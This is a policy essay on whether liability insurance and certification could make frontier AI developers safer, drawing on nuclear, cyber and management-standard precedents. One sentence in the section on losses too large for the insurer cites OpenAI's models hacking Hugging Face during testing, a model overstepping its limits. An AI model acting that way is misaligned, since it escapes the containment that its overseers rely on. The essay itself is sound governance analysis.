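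Cyber insurance may also have improved since Talesh gathered this evidence between 2016 and 2022. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that cyber insurers now scan their customers continuously, work with cloud providers that already hold much of the information insurers need, and have agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. A cloud provider's information could reveal a badly configured account that a questionnaire or an outside scan would miss. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026), a memo from the Fletcher School, where Wolff teaches, agrees that cyber insurers gave better security advice as data accumulated. These changes weaken the claim that insurers cannot learn to monitor, though requiring a control does not show that it prevents losses.

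It is harder to see who would fill the cloud provider's role for a frontier developer. Outside evaluators see some of the developer's testing, but no other company routinely holds a record of which warnings the developer's managers ignored. Trout correctly points out that testing a live AI system is cheap compared with testing a nuclear plant, but most cyber insurers sent questionnaires even though experts could have tested the computer networks.

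### Trout's reply

Trout's main objection concerns the starting point. Skeptics emphasize moral hazard, and argue that an insurer's efforts may do no more than offset it. Trout replies that insurers can do more than this when firms were taking too little care to begin with. Write *x₀* for a developer's care without insurance, *m* for the care it drops once insured, and *r* for the care its insurer persuades it to add. Its care with insurance is then

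*x₀ − m + r*

Insurance improves care if *r* is greater than *m*. If *x₀* already equals *x\**, the level that is best for society, the insurer can at most restore that level. The further *x₀* falls below *x\**, the larger the possible gain.

Trout thinks frontier developers start well below *x\**. They are racing for a huge market, and a catastrophe could bankrupt them before they had paid their victims. Each pays the full cost of its safety research, but competitors share the benefits, and each would suffer if another company's accident turned the public against AI. Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters.

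Fire insurance shows how an insurer might correct such a problem. Suppose a fireproof wall costs $10,000 and would save a homeowner $6,000 in expected damage and the neighbors $9,000. The homeowner will not build it. An insurer that covers the whole street would save $15,000 in expected claims, so it would gain $5,000 by paying for the wall. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise fund safety research that none of them would fund alone.

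The comparison works only if the insurer bears most of the loss. An insurer that covers the first $300 million of a $10 billion disaster saves no more than $300 million by preventing it. Trout recognizes that insurers are reluctant to cover AI catastrophes and proposes an insurer owned by the developers or, failing that, a government mandate.

Trout also argues that crude pricing, which needs no compliance documents, does some good. Cyber insurance is profitable even though its prices depend on things like company size, so these measures must predict total losses fairly well. If AI premiums rise with the scale of deployment, a developer pays more as it takes more risk. In the example, a developer that doubled the use of its models might pay $8 million instead of $4 million. But the extra $4 million is under 1% of revenue for any developer large enough to face the main duties in the state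 laws, so it would rarely change the developer's plans. A careful developer would also still pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Trout accepts that insurers who ignore precautions lose an important means of encouraging them.

### More cover without more care

Abraham, who wrote the 2022 critique with Schwarcz, and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic about the market in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They predict that worries about whether insurers can cover AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted." Many existing policies already provide "silent" cover, meaning they would pay for some AI losses without mentioning AI. Abraham and Sharkey expect policies written specifically for AI to grow as cyber insurance did, from tiny beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

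The exclusions that CSIS describes are already removing some of the silent cover. Trout fears a more sudden withdrawal, like the one after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when insurers that had lost $32.5 billion limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right, their prediction is only about whether developers will be able to buy cover. Silent cover doesn't reward care, because the insurer hasn't charged for the AI risk. Cyber insurance grew into a large business while, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, doing little for security, and AI insurance could likewise grow without doing much for safety.

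The skeptics accept that compulsory disclosure would help insurers. EconoFact expects it to widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price and manage, and Schwarcz and Wolff believe that earlier reporting would have produced a stronger cyber insurance industry. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that underwriters are currently pricing uncertainty instead of risk because they lack independent evaluations of models. If an insurer adds $1 million to every $4 million premium because it does not trust its own estimates, better data on losses would let it remove the extra charge, but careful and careless developers would save the same amount.

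To reward care, the insurer would also need to know which safeguards developers had in place when losses occurred and when they did not. Schwarcz and Wolff hope that regulators will collect this information. The insurer would then have to confirm that its own customer had the safeguards that worked, which cyber insurers failed to do. For example, a developer could truthfully report outside testing even if the testers had only two days with an early version of the model.

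## The case that insurers should do the verifying themselves

Cyber insurers mostly relied on what their customers told them, but insurers might examine AI developers more closely if the law put enough of their own money at risk. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes a law that would require frontier developers to buy liability insurance and leave insurers to judge how safely each developer works. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, offers this as an alternative to IVOs, the licensed private verifiers that Allen and Fathom favor.

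### Who hires the verifier

Under most IVO proposals, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. An IVO that wants repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for one that is. Supporters expect competition to make verifiers better, but Weil expects it to make them laxer, as it did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

Supporters answer that the government can revoke a lenient IVO's license. Weil replies that officials could do this only if they could tell a lenient verdict from a sound one and withstand pressure from powerful companies. Lawmakers turned to private verifiers because they doubted that the government had such officials. If it did, it would have much less need for IVOs. This objection is serious, but spot checks take fewer experts than full assessments, so a government might be able to check IVOs' work even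 if it couldn't do the full assessments itself.

An insurer has a different reason to assess a developer's risk accurately, since it pays the claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the customer if it overestimates it. Its money stays at risk until the policy ends, so it also has reason to keep monitoring the developer and to make cover conditional on fixing any problems. It could employ the same specialists as an IVO, or hire an independent firm that would then answer to the insurer.

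Allen replies in the CSIS report that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas IVOs would need a public license. The state bills' rules against conflicts of interest and against misleading an IVO support this reply, but developers would still pay their verifiers, and even a verifier that owns no shares in a developer may want that developer's next contract. Allen also points out that an insurer relying on an IVO would still be risking its own money. Since Weil would let insurers use outside evaluators, the two disagree mainly about whether the developer or the insurer should choose the verifier and be able to replace it.

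### Two precedents from fire and car insurance

Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private certifier whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL to test their goods, yet people trust the mark. Weil thinks UL's history supports having insurers do the verifying. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. It earned its authority while it answered to companies that lost money when it was wrong. Weil argues that manufacturers can safely pay for the tests today because the people who buy a product are usually the people it might hurt, so they want the mark to be reliable.

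Many potential victims of frontier AI are not its customers. A model that attacks a company's network might harm neither its developer nor its user, so customers would put little pressure on the developer to prevent the attack. Weil's argument is weaker when the customer bears the loss. A shop that buys an AI agent to handle refunds loses its own money when the agent misbehaves, so it has reason to want a reliable AIUC-1 certificate, just as a homeowner has reason to want a reliable UL mark.

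The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is closer to what Weil wants. Car insurers fund it, and its ratings cover how well a car avoids hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which car a driver buys, but the driver's insurer pays for their injuries because nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance. Joint funding also stops insurers from using test results that only a rival paid for, a problem that discourages any single insurer from inspecting a developer.

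AI models would be harder for insurers to test and rate than cars, however. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can buy a car and crash it, and insurers see enough collisions to learn whether its ratings predict claims. An insurer would need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and might wait decades for a disaster to check its rating against.

### What Weil's law would require

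Developers have little reason to buy cover for damages they could never pay themselves, so Weil would make cover compulsory. The government would set the minimum amount and check that insurers were solvent and treated customers properly. Weil argues that neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe. Congress could add the insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight.

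The insurer would set its price from facts it could observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys its models. It would charge more where the evidence was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by making its models easier to evaluate, even before anyone had shown that they were safer. Policies would last a year and cover the developer's whole operation. Changes such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment during the year.

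A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, much as it could shop for a lenient IVO. Weil answers that a lenient insurer would pay for its mistakes. But when disasters are rare, it might not pay for a long time. In the earlier example, a careless developer has a 6% chance of a disaster each year and should pay $6 million for full cover. An insurer that charged it $2 million would still have a 54% chance of going ten years without a claim. By then the underwriter who set the price might have moved on. Trout reports that scholars have noticed this problem in cover for harms that take years to appear, where underwriters are tempted to sell more policies now by charging too little and leave the losses to their successors.

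Weil accepts that putting an insurer's money at risk is not enough. The insurer must also hold enough capital to pay the losses it covers, and the developer must keep a share of each loss.

### How a liability shield discourages checking

Some IVO bills would give verified developers a liability shield, so those developers would gain mainly from the precautions that earn it. Without a shield, a developer gains from any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids, even one no verifier has thought of. For example, if an IVO required only the test described earlier, which used single messages in English, and passing it blocked every lawsuit, the developer would save nothing in damages by also testing longer conversations.

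Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that if safe harbors protected developers from liability, insurance "would cease to accurately track risk", even if a state required every developer to buy it.

To see what happens to inspections, let *D* be the harm that unnoticed faults at a developer can be expected to cause each year, and *f* the share of it that an inspection would prevent. Let *k* be the cost of the inspection and *s* the share of claims that the shield defeats. If the insurer otherwise pays for all the harm, an inspection saves it money only when

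*(1 − s) × f × D > k*

Suppose the faults would cause $1 million of harm a year, and a $300,000 inspection would prevent half of it. Without a shield, the insurer spends $300,000 to save $500,000, so it inspects. If a shield defeats half of all claims, the inspection saves the insurer only $250,000, so it doesn't inspect. The inspection would still have prevented $500,000 of harm, but the victims now bear half of that.

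The insurer might find it more profitable to check whether the developer told its IVO the truth. Under Ohio's bill, a developer that misled its IVO could lose its shield, leaving the insurer to face the full claim. Such checks would make IVO findings more reliable, but they would not uncover faults that the IVO never looked for.

A cap on total liability need not have this effect. If an insurer covers the first $500 million of any loss and the law caps the developer's liability at $10 billion, the insurer pays the same amount as it would without the cap. It therefore has just as much reason to inspect, although the developer has less reason to prevent losses above $10 billion.

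### Trout's narrower mandate

Trout also wants compulsory insurance, but for fewer companies and fewer harms. Only developers at the very frontier would have to buy it, and it would cover specified catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each policy would provide at least about $2 billion in coverage. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength, and a captive that covers only its parent would not qualify. Trout's employer, the AI insurer AIUC, might gain from such a law, though two research organizations, not AIUC, funded the paper.

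Trout rejects an alternative in which many AI companies would have to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Trout expects insurers in that market to compete on price, make only modest efforts to assess risk in advance and learn from claims as they arrive. The largest developers would use their captives. A captive shares its parent's interests, so it would do little to correct a parent that was overconfident or racing its competitors.

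An insurer that would owe $2 billion after a single disaster could not wait to learn from claims, so it would have to work out in advance how a disaster might happen and which precautions would prevent it. Trout cites some support from research on pollution. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made harm worse, while insurance against severe pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, seems to have reduced it. But inspectors can recognize a sound tank with more confidence than anyone can yet recognize a safe frontier model.

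Insurers may refuse to sell such policies. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail for limits well beyond $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't form one, the government would make insurance companies cover them jointly through a pool.

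Either insurer would probably have no competitors, so it could pay for a thorough inspection without fearing that a rival would use the result to undercut it. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, and it would profit from safety research that helped them all. Even Abraham and Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers regulate well in general, accept that specialized insurers can be good at reducing losses.

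Trout also sees a danger in monopoly. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry. A sole insurer that developed better precautions might raise that standard for all its customers and end up paying more claims. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the developer would pay for the harm whatever its competitors did. In a mutual with only a few owners, each might want strict inspections for its competitors and lenient ones for itself. Trout hopes the required financial rating would help the insurer resist pressure to charge too little.

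### Three inspectors at a nuclear plant

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as the precedent for AI. In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because they could not buy enough liability insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to a 2021 report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, private insurers covered the first $60 million of damage from an accident and the government promised the next $500 million. Congress later made reactor owners share the cost of an accident at any plant, and by 1982 private insurance and these shared payments had replaced the government's promise.

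Insurers met the demand by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which has 21 member companies and covers each plant's liability up to $500 million. John Quattrocchi, an ANI executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the pool faced potentially catastrophic losses, poor predictability, few customers and little premium income. An insurer of frontier developers would face the first three problems. Quattrocchi credited the Act with making the risk insurable (*Testimony of John L. Quattrocchi*, 2002). The Act caps liability, directs claims to the plant's operator, and lets victims of a severe accident recover damages without proving fault.

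ANI is one of three bodies that inspect the plants, along with the NRC, which is the public regulator, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects for the industry. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to the involvement of chief executives and to harsh private reviews by their peers. INPO cannot fine anyone, but Trout recounts that it once told a utility's board and the NRC about warnings the utility had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

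Insurance reinforces these reviews. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, requires its members to join INPO, and it writes nearly all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). A utility that refused to let its peers inspect it would therefore have trouble insuring its reactor.

Claims Journal reported that a year after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, reactors ran about 60% of the time, and that they ran more than 90% of the time in the three years before its 2010 article. These figures measure reliability, which may go with safety, but they don't show which inspectors were responsible for the improvement. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, describes the whole system as a partnership between the federal government, private insurers and power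 companies. The nuclear record therefore better supports adding insurers to other inspectors than relying on insurers alone.

Nuclear operators also have more of their own property at stake than AI developers, whose models could still work after harming strangers. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island may have cost the utility more than it cost the public, and the cleanup alone was expected to cost about $1 billion.

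### How inspections entered the premium

*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reported that ANI based its premiums at the time on the reactor's size and on the people and property nearby. Once a reactor had operated for two years, ANI also applied an "Engineering Rating Factor", which drew on radiation exposure, significant events, the condition of the containment structure and the plant's performance with its regulator. The factor could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%.

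The average premium was about $800,000 a year, so the best-rated plant would have paid roughly $640,000 and the worst-rated $1,040,000. That $400,000 difference was small compared with the several million dollars per plant that it cost to install the safety systems the NRC demanded after Three Mile Island. Utilities could also usually pass premiums on to customers. ANI's inspection-based pricing therefore gave operators only a weak reason to improve by itself.

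An AI insurer might have more influence than a nuclear insurer because its premiums would be larger. The NRC reports that the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. At the rates Trout expects, a developer would pay $30 million to $50 million for the same limit. If an engineering factor moved a $40 million premium by the same percentages, the gap between the best and worst ratings would be $20 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of testing.

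It is hard to tell how well nuclear insurers judged the risk. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation, whereas a government study had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But Dubin and Rothwell noted that high premiums might simply reflect high administrative costs. Even assuming these costs took 60% of the premium, they calculated that ANI expected an accident with substantial harm outside the plant about once in 110 years. Such accidents should be rarer than core damage, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile. Premiums may have been high because insurers understood the danger, because they were unsure of it, or because they had large expenses.

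### When the insurer relies on the regulator

Trout cites the agreement of ANI's ratings with NRC reports and INPO's safety index as evidence that ANI distinguished safe plants from unsafe ones. But ANI partly based its ratings on plants' regulatory performance, so they would have tended to match the NRC's findings even if ANI's own engineers had added nothing.

American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* says that the company's inspections are independent of those by the NRC and INPO, but that it stays in touch with both "to minimize redundant effort." Coordinating this way saves money, and an insurer should use what a good regulator has found, but it may then stop looking for what the regulator missed.

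In the inspection example, unnoticed faults would cause $1 million of harm a year, and the insurer would spend $300,000 to prevent half of it. Suppose a public auditor examines the developer first, and the insurer believes the audit removes 60% of the expected harm. An inspection would prevent half of the remaining $400,000, which is less than it costs, so the insurer relies on the audit without checking it. If the audit removes only 20% of the expected harm, $800,000 remains, and an inspection would have prevented $400,000 of it.

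An insurer of AI developers would have particular reason to be careful about relying on several favorable reports. ANI's engineers can compare their own observations with those of two other teams that visit the plant. An AI insurer might instead find that a state audit, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an IVO's report all relied on tests the developer had run itself, in which case the three together would be little better evidence than one.

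Trout raises the opposite concern, that effective private inspection could give the government less reason to build its own expertise. Insurers and regulators could each come to depend on the other's work. Trout thinks they can also help each other, as when car insurers lobbied for a law requiring airbags.

### Losses too large for the insurer

Weil concedes that an insurer has little more to lose from the worst disasters than a paid auditor does. No private company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19, which Weil says cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The insurer would itself be judgment-proof, so its premiums would hardly reflect such risks. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. But that oversight would need officials who understand frontier models, and Weil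 objects to licensing IVOs because the government lacks such officials.

Weil's stronger reply is that many precautions prevent both ordinary and extreme losses. Better containment during testing might have stopped OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face, and it would also help against a model trying to do something far worse. An insurer that encouraged such precautions to avoid the smaller claim would also reduce the larger risk. This argument is weaker for precautions aimed only at catastrophes. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would prevent few everyday claims, so an insurer that covered only everyday losses would have little reason to reward it.

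For larger losses, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes. Nuclear reactor owners already have to do this, currently up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the NRC. Sharing the cost would raise more money for victims and give each developer a reason to care how safely its competitors work.

How developers divided the cost of a catastrophe would affect their incentive to invest in safety. Dubin and Rothwell modeled how quickly a nuclear utility would install a new safety system under different rules. The average plant would wait 3.81 years if every owner owed $5 million per reactor after an accident, and still 3.58 years if every owner owed $65 million. It would wait only 1.65 years if installing the system cut its share of the $65 million by 30%. These figures depend on assumptions about costs and accident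 rates, but they suggest that a larger bill improves safety much more when safer firms pay less of it. Someone would have to measure how safe each AI developer was before costs could be divided that way.

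## Do certified firms have fewer losses?

No claims records yet exist to show whether AI developers with a safety certificate lose less than those without one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents, had to assume the size of losses because systematic claim histories for agents "do not yet exist." It used cyber loss records to check that these amounts were realistic, but did not take claim frequencies from them.

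Some partial records of AI failures exist. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain that developers keep detailed logs of their own systems' failures, while academics and nonprofits track incidents across the industry but see only what becomes public. Many lawsuits are settled out of court. When an older policy covers AI without mentioning it, the insurer may never separate the AI claims from the rest. Some failures go unnoticed because an AI agent can keep producing plausible but wrong answers.

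The closest evidence comes from computer security, workplace safety and pollution, where certificates have a longer history. If certified firms in these fields have fewer losses, it may be because careful firms are more likely to seek certificates (selection) or because certification makes firms more careful (effect).

### The 92% figure for Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organizations for five basic defenses: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt software updates. For the basic certificate, an organization completes a self-assessment, which a certifying firm reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organization's systems.

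British ministers often say that organizations certified under Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark cited the figure as proof that the scheme improves security. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the figure to the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. It compares certified organizations with "those without it" and gives no sample size, dates or method.

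Earlier estimates were lower. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) put the reduction at 60% for small and medium-sized firms. A year later the agency put it at 80%, based on claims from 2022. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), identifies the comparison group for the 80% figure as organizations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The 92% figure may rest on the same comparison. Without the underlying numbers, nobody outside the insurer can tell whether the scheme improved between 2022 and 2024 or the mix of firms changed.

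Certified and uncertified holders of the same policy probably came to hold it in different ways, which weakens an otherwise sensible comparison. A certified British organization with turnover under £20 million can opt in to £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. An uncertified one presumably had to buy the policy, and firms that expect trouble are more likely to buy insurance. Some certified firms also told DSIT's researchers that they already had larger policies elsewhere. If they claimed on those after a serious attack, the claim might never appear in the figures of the insurer providing the £25,000 cover. Both differences would make the certificate look more protective than it is.

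The government's own records cannot show whether certified firms have fewer losses. In *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) repeated the 92% figure but said the government holds no data on whether certified organizations had reported an incident in the previous year. In an earlier answer, published by Parallel Parliament, the government said it did not know how many payouts the bundled insurance had made, because it was a commercial arrangement between certificate holders and IASME, the company that runs the scheme.

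For its evaluation, DSIT surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never held a certificate. It did not try to count attacks, which are infrequent and often go unreported. The responses suggest a good deal of selection in who gets certified. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the five defenses anyway, though DSIT notes that they may be more inclined toward security than other organizations, or overconfident. They rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others, but going through certification may have caused some of that worry. Holders are also a small group, with fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible organizations certified in early 2024, according to The Record.

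But the most common main reason these firms gave for seeking certification, cited by 35%, was that a contract required it. Only 16% said they wanted to improve their security. A firm that certifies to win a contract is not necessarily careful by nature, although firms that win such contracts may differ from others in ways that affect their claims.

Compulsory certification gives better evidence of an effect than voluntary certification, because careful firms are not the only ones that certify. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory across its network of partner firms and reported a fall of around 80% in security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. But St James's Place had no comparison group of partners without the requirement, so other security improvements could explain part of the fall,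 and IASME has an interest in publicizing a success.

### Which security practices predicted claims

Insurance brokers can compare firms in more detail because they hold both questionnaires and claims. For *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, the broking group Marsh McLennan matched its clients' answers about their security with American claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each practice, Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* calculated a ratio:

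*signal strength = P(incident | practice absent) / P(incident | practice present)*

A ratio of 2 means that firms without the practice were twice as likely to report an incident as firms with it.

| Practice | Share of firms that had it | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on every system | 96% | 5.58 |
| Central control of administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
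| Advanced security software on individual devices | 82% | 2.23 |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Fake phishing emails to train staff, at least yearly | 89% | 1.76 |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 53% | 1.57 |

These large differences weaken the claim that an insurer can learn nothing from a questionnaire. But they are poor evidence of what each practice does, because Marsh McLennan tested each one alone. The highest ratio depends on the 4% of firms that lacked a tool nearly all the others had. Those firms probably lacked other protections too, and if so, the ratio includes the effects of those gaps as well.

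The two rows on fixing flaws also fit selection better than effect. The target for fixing the less dangerous category of flaws predicted incidents better than the target for "critical" flaws, although one might expect quick repairs of critical flaws to prevent more incidents. One explanation is that most firms try to fix critical flaws quickly, while only unusually diligent ones set the same deadline for the rest. The answer would then be a sign of a diligent firm, regardless of how many incidents the repairs prevented.

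The results for multi-factor authentication were weaker than its reputation suggests. The ratio was 1.25 for firms that required it for remote logins. It was 0.85 for administrators and 0.84 for the most sensitive data, so firms with either of those two requirements reported incidents slightly more often than firms without it. Firms that required it in all three situations did better, with a ratio of 1.44. An insurer that gave a premium credit for any one of these requirements would have rewarded little or no reduction in reported incidents.

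Marsh McLennan has since tried to measure how thoroughly firms use each practice. Its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that the likelihood of a breach was 10% lower for each additional 25% of a firm's computers running software that detects and responds to attacks. This gradual pattern is somewhat better evidence that the software prevents breaches than knowing only whether a firm has it, but careful firms are also likely to install it more widely. Firms that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, even though a rehearsal mainly prepares a firm for what happens after an attacker gets in. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages better habits, but it is just as plausible that firms that are already well run are more likely to rehearse.

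Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies that linked security practices to real incidents or claims, eleven of them from industry. Reducing the number of ways into a network and installing updates quickly were the most consistent predictors of fewer incidents. A firm's size often predicted more than its defenses did. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Cyber insurers who priced by revenue, a measure of size, were therefore using one of the better predictors available.

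The review also found signs that a security practice can be a proxy for other precautions. Firms with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, compared with 81% for firms without it. Multi-factor authentication does nothing to restore locked files, so firms that used it were probably better prepared in general. Selection could also make good defenses look harmful in a simple comparison. Financial firms, for example, invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them.

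None of the 18 studies was a randomized trial, and few were designed to test cause and effect. Woods and Seymour, who had ties to the cyber insurer Coalition, concluded that how a firm implements a practice matters more than whether the firm has adopted it. Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%, yet it was the weakest of the eleven practices Marsh McLennan tested across whole firms. Firms may have switched it on for only some accounts, or faced more skilled attackers. A certificate that records only that a safeguard exists would not show how many accounts it covers.

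Another popular figure, that Cyber Essentials defenses address about 99% of weaknesses exposed to the internet, doesn't measure losses. In the 2019 version of that research, Such and colleagues invented four company networks and checked them against 200 real software weaknesses chosen at random. Of the 137 that affected the networks, the defenses fully or partly addressed 98.5%. The calculation assumed that firms install updates on time and gave every weakness equal weight, but attackers choose the weaknesses that work and exploit only about 5% of known ones. If an AI certificate were based on a fixed list of tests, the pass rate would also be a poor forecast of an insurer's losses.

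### Certificates for how a firm is managed

Cyber Essentials lists specific defenses, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how an organization manages its AI work. Older management-system standards for quality, the environment and worker safety are closer parallels to ISO/IEC 42001. Researchers have studied firms before and after they adopted those standards.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, pairing firms that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates declined slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching accounts for differences the researchers could see, such as size or industry, but not for better management, which might lead a firm both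 to adopt a standard and to stay in business. The result on costs matters most to an insurer, because a small drop in injuries is worth little if the total cost stays the same. ISO 9001 is meant to satisfy customers, so it is unsurprising that it did little for injured workers. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses harm to outsiders, but lets the organization decide how much harm is acceptable.

A standard aimed at injuries did better. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) used American government injury records to study workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. They tested the two explanations separately and found support for both. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. This is the most encouraging result for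 the view that certificates make firms more careful. However, it comes from a field where injuries are common enough for managers to see whether their changes work, and where the certificate covers the same harm that the study measured.

The evidence on the environmental standard ISO 14001 is similar but less settled. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analyzed over 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, even after the study adjusted for each facility's past pollution, its record of obeying the law, and the possibility that cleaner facilities had chosen to certify. That last adjustment depends on a statistical model of why facilities certify, so it is less reliable than an experiment.

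Even if certified firms improve on average, some may certify without changing what they do. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified Canadian organizations and found that much of their compliance was ceremonial, with daily work often departing from the written system. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance afterward than certified facilities that implemented it poorly. Both kinds of facility could show an insurer the same certificate, so the insurer would need the auditors' detailed findings or its own inspection to tell them apart.

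DSIT's survey provides limited, indirect evidence about ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard on which some insurers already rely. Of the 53 surveyed organizations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic defenses. The sample is small and the answers were self-reported, but if they were accurate, a firm can pass an audit of its security management while lacking a basic defense such as prompt updates. ISO/IEC 27001, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets a firm choose its controls based on its own risk assessment.

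### What happens when the insurer offers a discount

Let *U* be the claims that uncertified firms make, *C* the claims that certified firms make, and *C₀* the claims that the certified firms would have made without the certificate. The difference an insurer observes then has two parts:

*U − C = (U − C₀) + (C₀ − C)*

The first bracket is the difference due to selection, and the second is the certificate's effect. An insurer's records contain *U* and *C* but never *C₀*, so the Cyber Essentials figure cannot show how much of the reduction the certificate caused.

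If certified firms make fewer claims, an insurer can price its existing customers without knowing why. Suppose 100 uncertified firms make 10 claims a year, 100 certified firms make 2, and each claim costs $50,000. The insurer breaks even by charging each uncertified firm $5,000 a year and each certified firm $1,000.

Suppose the $4,000 discount persuades another 100 ordinary firms to get certified. If the difference was entirely due to selection, they still make 10 claims a year between them and cost the insurer $5,000 each, but pay only $1,000. If certification halves their claims, they cost $2,500 each, and the insurer loses $1,500 on each firm. It can raise the price for certified firms at the next renewal, but by then it will have undercharged them for a year because it relied on old claims data. An insurer can therefore base prices on selection only while the same kinds of firm keep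 seeking the certificate, and a generous discount changes which firms do.

A credit raises care only if it persuades firms to certify and certification then changes what they do. Hardly any of the certificate holders DSIT surveyed said they joined the scheme mainly for the free insurance, and even among firms with fewer than ten staff the share was only 1%. A £25,000 policy is a small reward, so a discount worth millions might persuade more firms. But far more firms joined because of contracts than because of insurance, which suggests that an AI developer's large customers may have more influence over whether it certifies than its insurer.

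### Developers with rare losses

The evidence applies best to businesses that deploy AI agents for similar tasks. There could be thousands of these businesses, and mistaken refunds or leaked customer records may happen often enough for an insurer to compare losses at certified and uncertified firms. The cyber studies suggest that the insurer should record how well each safeguard performs and how much of the business it covers. Trout and colleagues point out that AIUC-1, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, requires agents to reach set scores in tests. That should make AIUC-1 the better predictor of losses, but no claims data show that it is, and three of the report's authors work for AIUC, which maintains the standard.

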